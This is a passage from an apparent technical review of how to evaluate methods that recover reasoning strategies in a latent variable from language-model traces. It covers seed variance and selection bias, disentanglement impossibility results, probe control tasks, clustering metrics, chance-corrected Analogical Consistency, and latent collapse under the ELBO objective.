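An experimenter now tries three values of β, once each, and reports the best run. The best score is 70 unless all three runs miss it, which happens with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27. It is 50 only if all three runs score 50, with probability 1/27. That leaves 7/27 for a best score of 60, so the average reported score is

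(19 × 70 + 7 × 60 + 1 × 50) / 27 ≈ 66.7

| Runs tried | Average score of the best run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 64.4% |
| 3 | 66.7% |
| 6 | 69.1% |

The experimenter would also conclude that one β works better than the others, even though all three are equally good. If a new method gets six tries and the baseline gets three, the new method appears 2.4 points better even if the two are equally good.

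Testing the winning run on new problems may not correct this. If the run scored 70% because it learned a better z, it will score about 70% again. That score is right for that model but too high for the method, because someone who trains a new model with the same settings should expect 60%. To estimate the method's score, the experimenter has to retrain with the chosen settings and new seeds.

Testing on more new problems reduces the error that comes from chance in which problems were sampled. With 100 pairs of problems, the measured score of a model whose true score is 60% will typically be off by about 5 points in either direction. With 10,000 pairs, the typical error is about half a point. A parser can label 10,000 pairs quickly, so in a synthetic benchmark this error is easier to reduce than the variation between seeds.

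Using strategy labels to choose among three runs leaks at most 1.58 bits of label information, about as much as the label of a single trace. That is far too little to teach a model three procedures, but choosing runs this way can hide how rarely a method learns them.

### The precedent in image models

Researchers working on images had the same difficulty several years earlier, when they tried to learn *disentangled representations*, in which each latent number controls one factor of a picture, such as an object's position or size. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee this for arbitrary data without labels or further assumptions.

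The argument is easiest to follow with two factors. Let a be the horizontal position of a square and b its size, each drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Now rotate the two axes by 45 degrees:

u = (a + b)/√2, v = (a − b)/√2

The new numbers u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second image generator could convert u and v back to a and b and draw the same pictures with the same probabilities, but changing u alone would change both position and size. No one can tell from any number of pictures which generator produced them, so a method that uses only pictures gives no reason to choose a and b over u and v.

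Rotation works here because of the shape of the bell curve, but the theorem is more general. Locatello and colleagues showed that for any two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many transformations mix every factor with every other and leave the distribution of the data unchanged. This is true even of uniformly distributed factors, for which a rotation would change the distribution.

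The theorem does not directly cover a choice among three discrete procedures, and rotating z would not harm strategy recovery if the rotation were the same for every problem. Recovery is at risk when z changes meaning from one problem to the next. Suppose a positive z produces pairwise addition and a negative z produces left-to-right addition. A second model does the same, except that it swaps the two meanings on every list that starts with an odd digit. If z is equally likely to be positive or negative, both models produce each kind of trace half the time on every list. An experimenter can't distinguish the models from their traces alone, although only the first has a z that can be reused across lists.

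Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility that disentanglement works in practice, since real data may have structure that a well-chosen assumption can exploit. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) still starts from the impossibility result and adds the assumption that different latent numbers change the output in perpendicular directions. For example, suppose a moves the output 3 units in one direction and b moves it 1 unit at a right angle. The effects of u and v are then proportional to (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are not perpendicular, so the assumption rules out the rotated version. If a and b had equally large effects, the rotated version would also satisfy the assumption. Written traces consist of discrete symbols, so strategy recovery needs a different assumption, such as a preference for generators that use the same code on every problem.

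### Seeds, settings and methods

Locatello and colleagues also tested how much these ambiguities matter in practice. Using a design they fixed in advance, they compared six methods on seven data sets of mostly artificial images, with six settings per method and 50 seeds per setting, for a total of 12,600 models. The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), added an eighth data set and brought the total to more than 14,000.

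In the 2019 study, method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores on average. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. With a lucky seed, a run with a poor setting often beat a less lucky run with a good setting. If strategy recovery varied as much, a grid with one run per combination could easily rank the methods in the wrong order.

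Locatello and colleagues then tried to identify the good models without labels. They used the reconstruction error, the complete training objective and two other quantities, but found no clear relationship between these and the disentanglement scores.

They also tried choosing settings on one labeled data set and using them on another. In each of 10,000 trials, they picked the setting with the highest score for one seed and compared it, on a new seed, with a randomly selected model. Random choice would win about half of these comparisons.

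| What changed between selection and test | Selected setting did at least as well as a random one |
|---|---|
| seed only | 80.7% |
| seed and scoring method | 62.6% |
| seed and data set | 59.3% |
| seed, scoring method and data set | 54.9% |

Even with labels for the same data set, the selected setting lost about one comparison in five. On a different data set, it was only slightly better than a random choice. Locatello and colleagues also argued that finding one good run among many settings and seeds shows only that a good model exists, not how a user without labels could find it.

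### Selecting a model without labels

These experiments are old and studied small image models, but researchers still have not solved the selection problem. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) calls it a significant open problem and openly describes its own solution as "oracle validation". The experimenters tuned every method's settings with ground-truth scores to compare what the methods could do under good settings. This comparison is legitimate, and Altabaa and Lafferty's may be of the same kind, but the resulting score is an upper estimate of what a user without labels would get.

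The main label-free alternative is to look for agreement between runs. Duan and colleagues proposed a heuristic of this kind in 2019, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) pointed practitioners to it. The heuristic is to train a model with several seeds and favour settings whose runs learn similar representations. The idea is that there are many ways to mix the factors up but few ways to separate them, so runs that agree have probably separated them. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses this heuristic to choose settings for a method that looks for concepts in language model activations, but still describes model selection without labels as "notoriously difficult".

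An experimenter could adapt the heuristic to strategies by training five models with the same settings and giving their encoders the same thousand traces. If one encoder assigns similar values of z to two traces, the other four should too. The experimenter would first have to exclude models whose z has no effect on the trace, since five useless codes might also look alike. Even after that check, if the traces used four different separators, all five encoders might group traces by separator rather than by strategy.

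Altabaa and Lafferty's results suggest another candidate, the reconstruction error on the tokens the base model found hardest to predict. Across their methods, runs with lower error tended to have higher recovery scores. Measuring this error requires no labels, so an experimenter could use it to choose between runs. However, they present the relationship as an explanation of why their method works and have not tested it as a selection rule. It also comes from a benchmark in which the strategy is almost the only thing that varies once the problem is known. With random separators, the same rule would favor models that encode the separator, which is also hard to predict the first time it appears.

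### A cleaner protocol

A stricter experiment would divide the six families before any training, for example like this:

| Use | Families | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Development | grid paths, sorting, base conversion | available throughout |
| Final test | list summation, linear equations, multidigit addition | locked until all choices are final |

The development and test groups each have one family in which all strategies use the same symbols (grid paths or sums) and one in which the opening tag reveals the strategy (base conversion or addition). The experimenter can use the development labels to choose β, the size of z and the length of training, then retrain with new seeds and evaluate once on the test labels. The models may still train on unlabelled traces from the test families, because only the labels need to be withheld.

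Settings that work for grid paths may fail on sums, just as settings often failed to transfer between image data sets. A low test score would then reflect a poor choice of settings as much as a poor method, but it is the score a user with labels for only some tasks would get.

To claim that a model recovers strategies without labels, the experimenter needs a model-selection rule that uses no labels and is written down before the experiment starts. One possible rule would discard any model whose output, averaged over the router's choices of z, differs from the base model's by more than a fixed amount. It would then select the remaining model with the lowest reconstruction error on hard-to-predict tokens. Distributional Fidelity is unsuitable for the first step because it counts only traces that follow a listed strategy. Comparing the probabilities that the candidate and base models assign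 to the same traces would avoid this dependence on the list. The experimenter can use development families to check whether the rule tends to pick good models, and then use the test families to check whether it works elsewhere.

The report should include every seed, since an average can hide very different outcomes. If seven runs out of ten score 95% and three score 35%, neither the average of 77% nor the best score of 95% shows that a user who trains one model has a 30% chance of getting a nearly useless z. If the selection rule reliably rejects those three runs, the user can train several models and keep a good one.

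## Measuring whether a strategy has been recovered

After training, an evaluator can measure the base model's activations, the values of z that the encoder or router produces, and the traces that the generator writes when the evaluator sets z. Measurements on activations are the weakest evidence that z stands for a strategy, and tests that set z and check the resulting traces are the strongest. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In the 2020 version of their study of image models, Locatello and colleagues implemented seven measures of disentanglement and found that the measures did not always identify the same representations as disentangled.

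### Probes on activations

A linear probe's score is the share of held-out traces whose strategy it labels correctly from the base model's activations at one position. With three equally common strategies, random guessing scores about one third. A high score shows that the activations separate the strategies at that position, but it is not evidence about z, because the base model has no z.

On this benchmark, the score has a known upper limit, which is rare with natural data. Activations at a position depend only on the text up to that position, so no probe can beat the best guess from that text. Before the first step of a sum, the text is just the problem, and the program chose the strategy independently of the problem, so the limit is 1/3. After the first step on 3, 7, 2, 8, a trace that starts with 2+8 must be right-to-left, but one that starts with 3+7 could be left-to-right or pairwise.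 The best guess is therefore right on every right-to-left trace and half of the others, or 2/3 overall. Once the second step has begun, the limit is 100%. If a probe clearly exceeds these limits, the experiment probably contains a mistake, such as activations taken from a later position.

Differences in trace length can raise a probe's accuracy even if the model does no strategy-specific computation. Altabaa and Lafferty show probe accuracy by normalised position, presumably the position as a fraction of the trace's length. On [5,2,8,1,4], bubble sort reaches its halfway point after three states and merge sort after two. If the activations encode absolute position, as they often do, a probe at the halfway point could distinguish the two algorithms by length alone.

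### Control tasks for probes

A probe can learn the task itself, so its accuracy may reflect the probe more than the network. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising words. The paper defines *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

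| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the larger one learned random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

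Later work qualified the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy was substantially lower on a random network than on a trained one, and concluded that control accuracy depends on the network's representation as well as on the probe. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that random tags suit properties of single words, but that how to extend them to whole sentences is less clear.

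A strategy label applies to a whole trace, so an evaluator has to shuffle labels between traces and give every position in a trace the same shuffled label. This is equivalent to the control in *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies labels that change within a sequence and moves each sequence's complete series of labels to another sequence. On a parity task, the average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among activations at the same position in the reasoning, so a probe that relies only on position does as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. The same control would detect a strategy probe that relies on trace length.

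Shuffling the labels cannot show whether a probe relies on another feature that always accompanies the real label. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used 750 questions from three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). A probe on the activations of Qwen3-14B, a language model, predicted the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. In a test with 5,000 shuffles of the labels, the probability of getting such a result by chance was below 0.0002. But each kind of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so the probe may only have recognised the benchmark.

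Sahoo and colleagues then removed from the activations whatever a linear model could predict from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, roughly chance, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation. Their experiment can't establish this, because the benchmark and the reasoning label coincide perfectly. Removing one also removes the other, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the network did represent the kind of reasoning.

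Altabaa and Lafferty's benchmark avoids this problem for features of the question, because every question can appear with every strategy. The problem remains for features of the trace, such as the DIV that opens every repeated division. For these, the right comparison is with a classifier that uses only the text. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a test for whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions, requires both a random-label control and the strongest possible classifier built from surface differences. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also compares its probes with a baseline that uses only surface text. Altabaa and Lafferty describe neither kind of control for their probes.

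### Probes on z

Altabaa and Lafferty also train a linear probe, which they call Router Strategy Decodability, to predict a trace's strategy from the z that the router drew for that trace.

The encoder receives the finished trace, so a probe on the encoder's z could score 100% even if the generator ignored z. The router receives only the problem, so as long as the adapted model chooses strategies independently of the problem, a probe on the router's z can beat chance only if z affects the trace. A high score on the router's z is therefore evidence against latent collapse, in which the generator ignores z.

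However, the probe tests each z only on the problem for which the router drew it. Suppose the router draws −1 or 1 for lists that start with an even digit, and −2 or 2 for lists that start with an odd one. For both types of list, a negative number produces left-to-right addition and a positive number produces pairwise addition, so the probe can score 100% by using the sign. But the generator has never received 2 with a list that starts with an even digit, and it may respond by producing either strategy at random. Reusing a z from one list on another would then give the same strategy only 75% of the time, because it would always work when both lists are of the same type but only half the time when they are not.

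### Agreement between clusters and labels

An evaluator can also sort the values of z into groups with a clustering algorithm and compare the groups with the strategy labels. The comparison does not require matching each cluster to a strategy beforehand. The *Rand index* is the share of pairs of traces on which the clusters and the labels agree, either because both put the two traces together or because both keep them apart. The *adjusted Rand index* corrects this for chance:

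ARI = (Rand index − expected Rand index) / (1 − expected Rand index)

The *normalised mutual information* is the information that clusters and labels share, divided by the average of their entropies:

NMI = I(clusters; labels) / ½[H(clusters) + H(labels)]

The two measures can differ sharply. Take six traces, two from each of three strategies:

| Clustering | Rand index | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
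| one cluster per strategy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one cluster per trace | 0.80 | 0 | 0.76 |
| a single cluster | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Putting each trace in its own cluster requires no knowledge of the strategies, yet it scores 0.76 on NMI. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) explain why in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*. When each cluster has only one member, knowing the cluster identifies the trace and therefore its label, so the mutual information is as high as it can be. Their corrected version also counts the information needed to describe how clusters and labels overlap, which lowers the score for single-member clusters to 0. Plain NMI is a poor choice for measuring strategy recovery because a clustering algorithm can easily produce too many groups from the 64 continuous numbers in z.

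Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, recommend ARI when the true groups are large and equal in size, as they are in Altabaa and Lafferty's benchmark. For unbalanced groups with some small ones, they recommend *adjusted mutual information*, which subtracts the value expected by chance. That advice would apply to a base model that rarely uses one of its strategies. Evaluators should also state how they computed the expected value, because it depends on which random clusterings they average over, for example all those with the same group sizes or all those with the same number of groups (*The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, 2017).

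Pooling the task families can hide a good result. Altabaa and Lafferty found that, in their models trained on all six families, one region of z can stand for different strategies in different families. Suppose z has three clusters and each matches exactly one strategy in every family. The ARI within each family is then 1, but pooled over all 18 strategies, with many traces, it is only 0.21, because each cluster contains six different labels. That low score matters to someone who wants one code for all tasks, but not to someone who wants to control how a model sorts a list.

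ARI also has the encoder problem described above. If the evaluator clusters the encoder's z, the score can be perfect even if the generator ignores z.

### Weak and strong recovery

The names of z's values are arbitrary, so a method can recover strategies only up to a renaming. Altabaa and Lafferty define *weak recovery* as the case where z and the strategy determine each other on every problem, but the matching between them may differ from problem to problem. *Strong recovery* requires the same matching for all problems.

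They measure the distance from each with a sum of two conditional entropies, where X is the problem, S the strategy and Z the latent variable:

d_w = H(Z | X, S) + H(S | X, Z)

d_s = H(Z | S) + H(S | Z)

H(S | Z) is the uncertainty about the strategy that remains when z is known. H(Z | S) is the uncertainty about z that remains when the strategy is known, which is positive if z varies for reasons other than the strategy. d_w has the same two terms as d_s, but with the problem also known. Altabaa and Lafferty prove that d_w is 0 exactly when weak recovery holds, that d_s is 0 exactly when strong recovery holds, and that d_w is never larger than d_s.

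The smallest example has two equally likely problems and two equally likely strategies:

| | z = 0 | z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | left-to-right | pairwise |
| Problem B | pairwise | left-to-right |

Given the problem, z and the strategy determine each other, so both terms of d_w are 0 and d_w = 0. Without the problem, each value of z corresponds to left-to-right half the time and pairwise half the time, so H(S | Z) is 1 bit. By the same reasoning, H(Z | S) is 1 bit, so d_s = 2 bits, the largest possible value for two strategies and two values of z.

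Altabaa and Lafferty prove that such a flip leaves I(Y; Z | X) unchanged, so a training objective that rewards only information about the trace cannot prevent the flip.

Altabaa and Lafferty define both distances for a z with a fixed number of values. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative or infinite, so an evaluator would have to cluster their 64 numbers first. More importantly, the formulas use the encoder's z and the base model's traces but not the generator. An encoder could identify the strategy of every trace and reach d_s = 0 even if z had no effect on the generator's output. Strong recovery therefore describes the code, and an evaluator still has to check that the code controls the output.

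### Analogical Consistency

Altabaa and Lafferty's main measure tests that control directly:

1. Draw a problem X and let the router draw z for it.
2. Let the generator write a trace Y for X with that z.
3. Draw another problem X′ from the same family and let the generator write a trace Y′ for it with the same z.
4. Have the parser label both traces, and count how often the labels match.

Analogical Consistency is Pr[strat(Y) = strat(Y′)], the probability that the two traces Y and Y′ follow the same strategy. A score of 1 means they always do. The evaluator should leave out problems on which strategies tie.

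In the example with problems A and B, an independently drawn X′ is the same as X half the time. The labels match in those cases and differ in the others, so Analogical Consistency is 0.5. If the evaluator always picked an X′ different from X, the score would be 0.

A generator that ignores z and picks either strategy at random also scores 0.5 when X′ is drawn independently, so the measure cannot distinguish a z whose meaning changes between problems from one that has no effect. Running the generator twice on the same problem with the same z separates the two cases. In the example, the labels would always match, whereas a generator that ignores z would produce matching labels only half the time. This *same-problem consistency* is the behavioural counterpart of weak recovery, and the gap between it and Analogical Consistency shows how much the meaning of z changes from problem to problem.

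#### The chance level

A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless z would score. Suppose the generator ignores z and uses strategy s with overall frequency pₛ. If X and X′ are independent, so are the two traces. Both follow strategy s with probability pₛ × pₛ, and adding up over the strategies gives

chance level = Σₛ pₛ²

If z has no effect, the expected score is the sum of the squared strategy frequencies. For three equally common strategies, this is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. For a model that adds from left to right nine times in ten and uses two other strategies equally often the rest of the time, it is 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815, or 81.5%.

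A useful z can produce the same number. Suppose a model uses three strategies equally often, and each value of z leads to its own strategy 90% of the time and to each of the others 5% of the time. Two traces with the same z then match with probability 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815. Only the chance level separates the two models, so the score needs a correction of the same form as ARI:

corrected score = (Analogical Consistency − Σₛ pₛ²) / (1 − Σₛ pₛ²)

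The model with the useful z scores (0.815 − 0.333) / 0.667 ≈ 0.72, and the other scores 0. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure of agreement between two human raters, also subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Romano and colleagues note that it is closely related to ARI.

The strategy frequencies used to calculate chance level have to come from the adapted model. Suppose the base model uses three strategies equally, and the adapted model drops one, uses the other two equally and ignores z. The adapted model's Analogical Consistency is 0.5, which is chance level for its frequencies. Comparing it with the base model's chance level of 1/3 would make it look like an improvement.

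Same-problem consistency needs a different baseline. If a model tends to use one strategy on some problems and another on others, two traces for the same problem will often use the same strategy even if z has no effect. The baseline should be the sum of squared strategy frequencies for each problem, averaged over problems.

### Strategy loss

Suppose training turns the three-strategy model into one that writes a valid pairwise sum for every list, whatever z is. Any two traces have the same label, so Analogical Consistency is 1. Every trace is valid and follows a listed strategy, so Distributional Fidelity is also 1. The model gets perfect scores on both of Altabaa and Lafferty's main measures even though two of the three strategies are gone and z has no effect. Their combined measure, which they use to compare values of β, is the product of these scores, so it is also 1. This follows from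 the definitions and is not a claim about what their trained models did.

The chance correction exposes this case by making the score undefined. When the traces contain only one strategy, the chance level is 1 and the corrected score is (1 − 1) / (1 − 1), or 0/0, because there is no variation for z to control. An evaluator should report the score as undefined, since replacing it with 1 would count the loss of the other strategies as a success, and replacing it with 0 would confuse that loss with latent collapse.

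The corrected score is also unreliable when the loss is nearly complete. With frequencies of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the chance level is about 0.961, so an error of one percentage point in Analogical Consistency shifts the corrected score by about 0.25.

Partial loss can escape the correction entirely. If the adapted model drops one strategy and z controls the other two perfectly, the corrected score is 1. The evaluator therefore also needs to compare how often the base model and the adapted model use each strategy. One suitable measure is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies:

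| Base model | Adapted model | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3 |

The comparison should also count unlisted and invalid traces.

Overall frequencies can still miss the loss of a strategy on individual problems. Suppose the base model uses left-to-right and pairwise addition equally often on every list. After training, the router always selects left-to-right for lists that start with an even digit and pairwise for the rest, and the generator follows z on every list. The overall frequencies haven't changed, and Analogical Consistency and its corrected score are both 1. But the model now uses only one strategy on each list. Comparing frequencies problem by problem detects this loss, giving a distance of 0.5 on every list.

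This more detailed comparison needs many traces per problem, because sampling error alone produces some distance between two identical models. A good baseline is the distance between two sets of traces sampled from the base model.

### A z that carries more than the strategy

A method can pass Analogical Consistency even when z encodes details other than the strategy. Suppose z has 12 values, one for each combination of three strategies and the four random separators proposed for the benchmark, and the generator always uses the strategy and separator that z specifies. Each value of z then always produces the same strategy, so Analogical Consistency is 1 and H(S | Z) is 0. But each strategy has four equally likely values of z, so H(Z | S) and d_s are both 2 bits.

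That is the same d_s as in the example with problems A and B, where z was useless as a reusable control. An evaluator should report the two terms separately, because a positive H(S | Z) means that z does not fix the strategy across problems, whereas a positive H(Z | S) alone means that z also distinguishes things other than strategy.

The additional detail does not matter to someone who only wants a pairwise sum, since any of the four pairwise values will produce one. It does matter to someone who counts a model's strategies by counting the values of z, because the result, 12, overstates the number of strategies. It also matters to someone who tries several values to get different strategies, because two different values share a strategy in 3 of 11 cases. And if one value of z leads to more correct answers than another, the cause could be the separator rather than the strategy.

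Analogical Consistency is probably the better main score for control, because it tests what the generator does and doesn't penalize harmless detail. d_s more directly measures whether z *is* the strategy.

### Uncertainty and averages

All of these scores come from samples and need confidence intervals. If 300 independent pairs of traces show no mismatch, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level. Pairs that reuse the same z are not independent, so trying 100 values of z on 100 pairs of problems each gives 10,000 results but not 10,000 independent ones. The interval should come from a *bootstrap* that resamples whole values of z with all their results, recomputes the score each time and records how much it varies. This interval describes one trained model and does not include the variation between seeds.

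A measure can be confounded even when its confidence interval is narrow. Sahoo and colleagues planned to use 2,000 bootstrap samples as well as the 5,000 shuffles, but their probe still could not distinguish the reasoning from the benchmark.

Evaluators should also report scores for each task family, as Altabaa and Lafferty do by plotting per-task values beside their averages. Suppose a method scores 1 in base conversion and multidigit addition, where the opening tag identifies the strategy, and 1/3 in the other four families. The method is no better than chance in those four and may have learned only a keyword in the first two, yet its average Analogical Consistency of 0.56 looks like moderate success in all six. Chance levels can also differ between families when the model's strategy frequencies differ, so evaluators should correct each family's score for chance before averaging.

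None of the measures can separate a procedure from its opening tag, but for other failures an evaluator can combine measures that cover each other's gaps:

| Measure | Generator ignores z | Meaning of z changes between problems | Strategy loss | Extra detail in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on base model's activations | no | no | no | no |
| Probe on router's z | yes | often | no | no |
| ARI on encoder's z | no | yes | no | if the clusters are fine enough |
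| d_w | no | no | no | yes |
| d_s | no | yes | no | yes |
| Distributional Fidelity | no | no | no | no |
| Analogical Consistency, uncorrected | only beside the chance level | only beside the chance level | no | no |
| Analogical Consistency, corrected | yes | yes | only if complete (undefined) | no |
| Same-problem consistency, corrected | yes | no | only if complete (undefined) | no |
| Strategy frequencies, problem by problem | no | no | yes | no |

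## Why fitting the traces is not enough, and what the experiments found

An adapted model can reproduce the base model's traces perfectly even when its latent variable z has no effect. Altabaa and Lafferty found that the usual way of training a latent variable model tends to produce this result, and that a loss based on the base model's uncertainty does much better. Much of the difficulty arises because the generator starts as a copy of a model that already produces the right traces.

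### How z enters the network

The same network serves as both the router and the generator. After it reads the problem, two small added layers compute a mean and a variance for each of the 64 numbers in z, and the router samples each number from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. Another added layer converts the 64 numbers into a vector like a token embedding, which the network reads as an extra token. The generator then writes the trace using the problem, the extra token and its own earlier steps.

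The encoder has the same design but computes its means and variances from both the problem and the finished trace. Both copies of the base model are trained with LoRA, which adds a correction with far fewer parameters than the model's weights. This keeps the adapted model close to the base model.

Bell curves don't quite suit a choice between strategies. Suppose one number in z separates two strategies, and the encoder puts left-to-right traces near −1 and pairwise traces near 1. The router has to cover both with a single bell curve centred on 0, so it sometimes draws values near 0, which the encoder rarely produces. This may do little harm if the generator maps every negative number to one strategy and every positive number to the other.

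### The standard objective

The standard loss for such a model is the negative of the *conditional ELBO* (evidence lower bound). For a problem x and a trace y, it is

loss = E[−log g(y | x, z)] + β · KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ r(z | x))

where q is the encoder, r the router and g the generator, and E averages over values of z drawn from the encoder.

The first term, the reconstruction error, measures how improbable the trace is under the generator, given the encoder's z. The error is 1 bit if the generator gives the trace a probability of ½, and 0 if the probability is 1.

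The second term is the penalty. The KL (*Kullback–Leibler*) divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution over z is from the router's. Without the penalty, the encoder could put details of the trace into z that the router could never supply, because it sees only the problem. If the encoder always assigns z = 1 to a pairwise trace and the router gives z = 1 a probability of ½, the penalty is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

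With β = 1, the loss for a trace is at least −log p, where p is the probability that the whole adapted model gives the trace, averaged over the router's choices of z. Lowering the loss therefore makes the adapted model fit the traces, but the fit doesn't depend on whether the model uses z.

The list 3, 7, 2, 8 with two equally likely traces is enough to show this. Let z be 0 or 1, and let the router choose each value half the time:

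| Encoder | Generator | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| picks z at random | ignores z | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 | 1 |
| identifies the strategy | ignores z | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| picks z at random | follows z nine times in ten | 1.74 | 0 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| identifies the strategy | always follows z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

At β = 1, the useless code in the first row and the perfect code in the last row both have a loss of 1 bit. This is the base model's uncertainty about the trace, and no model can do better. A generator copied from the base model starts in the first row, so its loss is already optimal and training cannot lower it.

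### Why a smaller β may not be enough

At β = 0.1, the perfect code is better, with a loss of 0.1 against 1. But both middle rows are worse than the first. The loss rises if the encoder learns to identify strategies before the generator uses z, or if the generator starts to follow z before z means anything.

Small changes have the same problem. Suppose the encoder's z matches the strategy with probability ½ + ε, and the generator follows z with probability ½ + δ. For small ε and δ, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), the loss is approximately

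ln 2 + 2δ² − 4εδ + 2βε²

If either ε or δ is 0, changing the other can only raise the loss, so both must change to lower it. Setting both to 0.01 with β = 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.00018 nats from a starting value of 0.693. The first row is therefore not a true minimum when β is below 1, but the slope there is zero, and even a joint change lowers the loss very slowly at first. A real network starts near this point, not exactly at it, because the extra token slightly disturbs the generator.

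Researchers had seen latent collapse in text models long before this benchmark. A generator that can read its own earlier tokens often predicts the next one well without z, even when it learns from scratch. Starting from an already trained model worsens the problem. Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead train latent vectors and a text generator together in *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation*. A fast optimisation fits the vectors to each text, and a slower one trains the parameters shared across texts. Their latent vectors can therefore become useful while the generator still has most of its task to learn, whereas Altabaa and Lafferty's generator has already learned everything about the traces except how to use z.

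### Dividing by the base model's loss

Altabaa and Lafferty keep the penalty and replace the reconstruction error with

R = (1/c) · Σₜ aₜ · [−log g(yₜ | x, z, y₍<t₎)]

The sum runs over the tokens of the trace, y₍<t₎ is the text before token t, and aₜ is the weight of that token. The constant c is the base model's average loss per token, measured once on its own traces. If the generator predicts tokens exactly as the base model does, R averages 1. An R of 0.15 means 15% of the base model's loss remains when the generator has z.

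The division matters because a strategy may be uncertain at only one or two tokens in a long trace. Consider 20 tokens, three equally likely strategies and no other uncertainty. The strategy accounts for ln 3, or 1.10 nats per trace, which is only 0.055 nats per token. A z that identifies the strategy removes this loss and costs a penalty of 1.10β:

| β | Penalty for the strategy code | Worth it if the error is averaged over tokens (saves 0.055)? | Worth it if the error is divided by c (saves 1)? |
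|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | no | no |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | no | yes |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | yes | yes |

The third column applies to the standard baseline only if the baseline averages its error over tokens, as language model software often does. Altabaa and Lafferty call the baseline's error "unnormalized" but do not state whether they sum or average it. If they sum it, the strategy code reduces the error by 1.10 nats, which outweighs the penalty for using the code at every β below 1.

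For traces of equal length, dividing an average error by a constant is the same as lowering β, apart from the overall scale of the loss. With c = 0.055, the new objective at β = 0.01 has the same minimum as an averaged baseline at β = 0.00055, far below the smallest value that Altabaa and Lafferty tried. Some of the new objective's advantage could therefore come from a weaker penalty. The weaker penalty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because at β = 0.01 using the strategy code should lower the baseline's total loss too, however they computed the error, and the baseline still did poorly there. A baseline sweep that continued to much smaller values of β would show how much the weaker penalty contributes.

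### Weighting the branching tokens

The weights aₜ concentrate the loss on tokens that the base model predicts poorly. A token's *surprisal* is −log of the probability the base model gave it. For example, in a four-token trace where the third token decides the strategy, the base model might give that token a probability of about 31%, a surprisal of 1.7 bits, and each of the others about 93%, or 0.1 bits.

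1. The four surprisals are 0.1, 0.1, 1.7 and 0.1, with a total of 2 and an average of 0.5.
2. Dividing each by the total gives preliminary weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.85 and 0.05.
3. With these weights, the base model's loss would be 1.46 bits, which is 2.92 times its ordinary average.
4. Dividing the weights by 2.92 restores the average of 0.5 and gives final weights of 0.017, 0.017, 0.291 and 0.017.

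A setting γ controls how sharply the weights concentrate, by raising each surprisal to the power γ before the second step. The example uses γ = 1. With γ = 0, all tokens get 0.25, and with γ = 2, the branching token gets 0.294 and each of the others 0.001. A second setting, α, mixes these weights with equal ones. Altabaa and Lafferty also test inverse weights, which favour the tokens that the base model already predicts well:

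| Weighting | Each predictable token | Branching token | Share of the base model's loss at the branching token |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 85% |
| by surprisal | 0.017 | 0.291 | 99% |
| half and half (α = 0.5) | 0.134 | 0.271 | 92% |
| by inverse surprisal | 1.25 | 0.074 | 25% |

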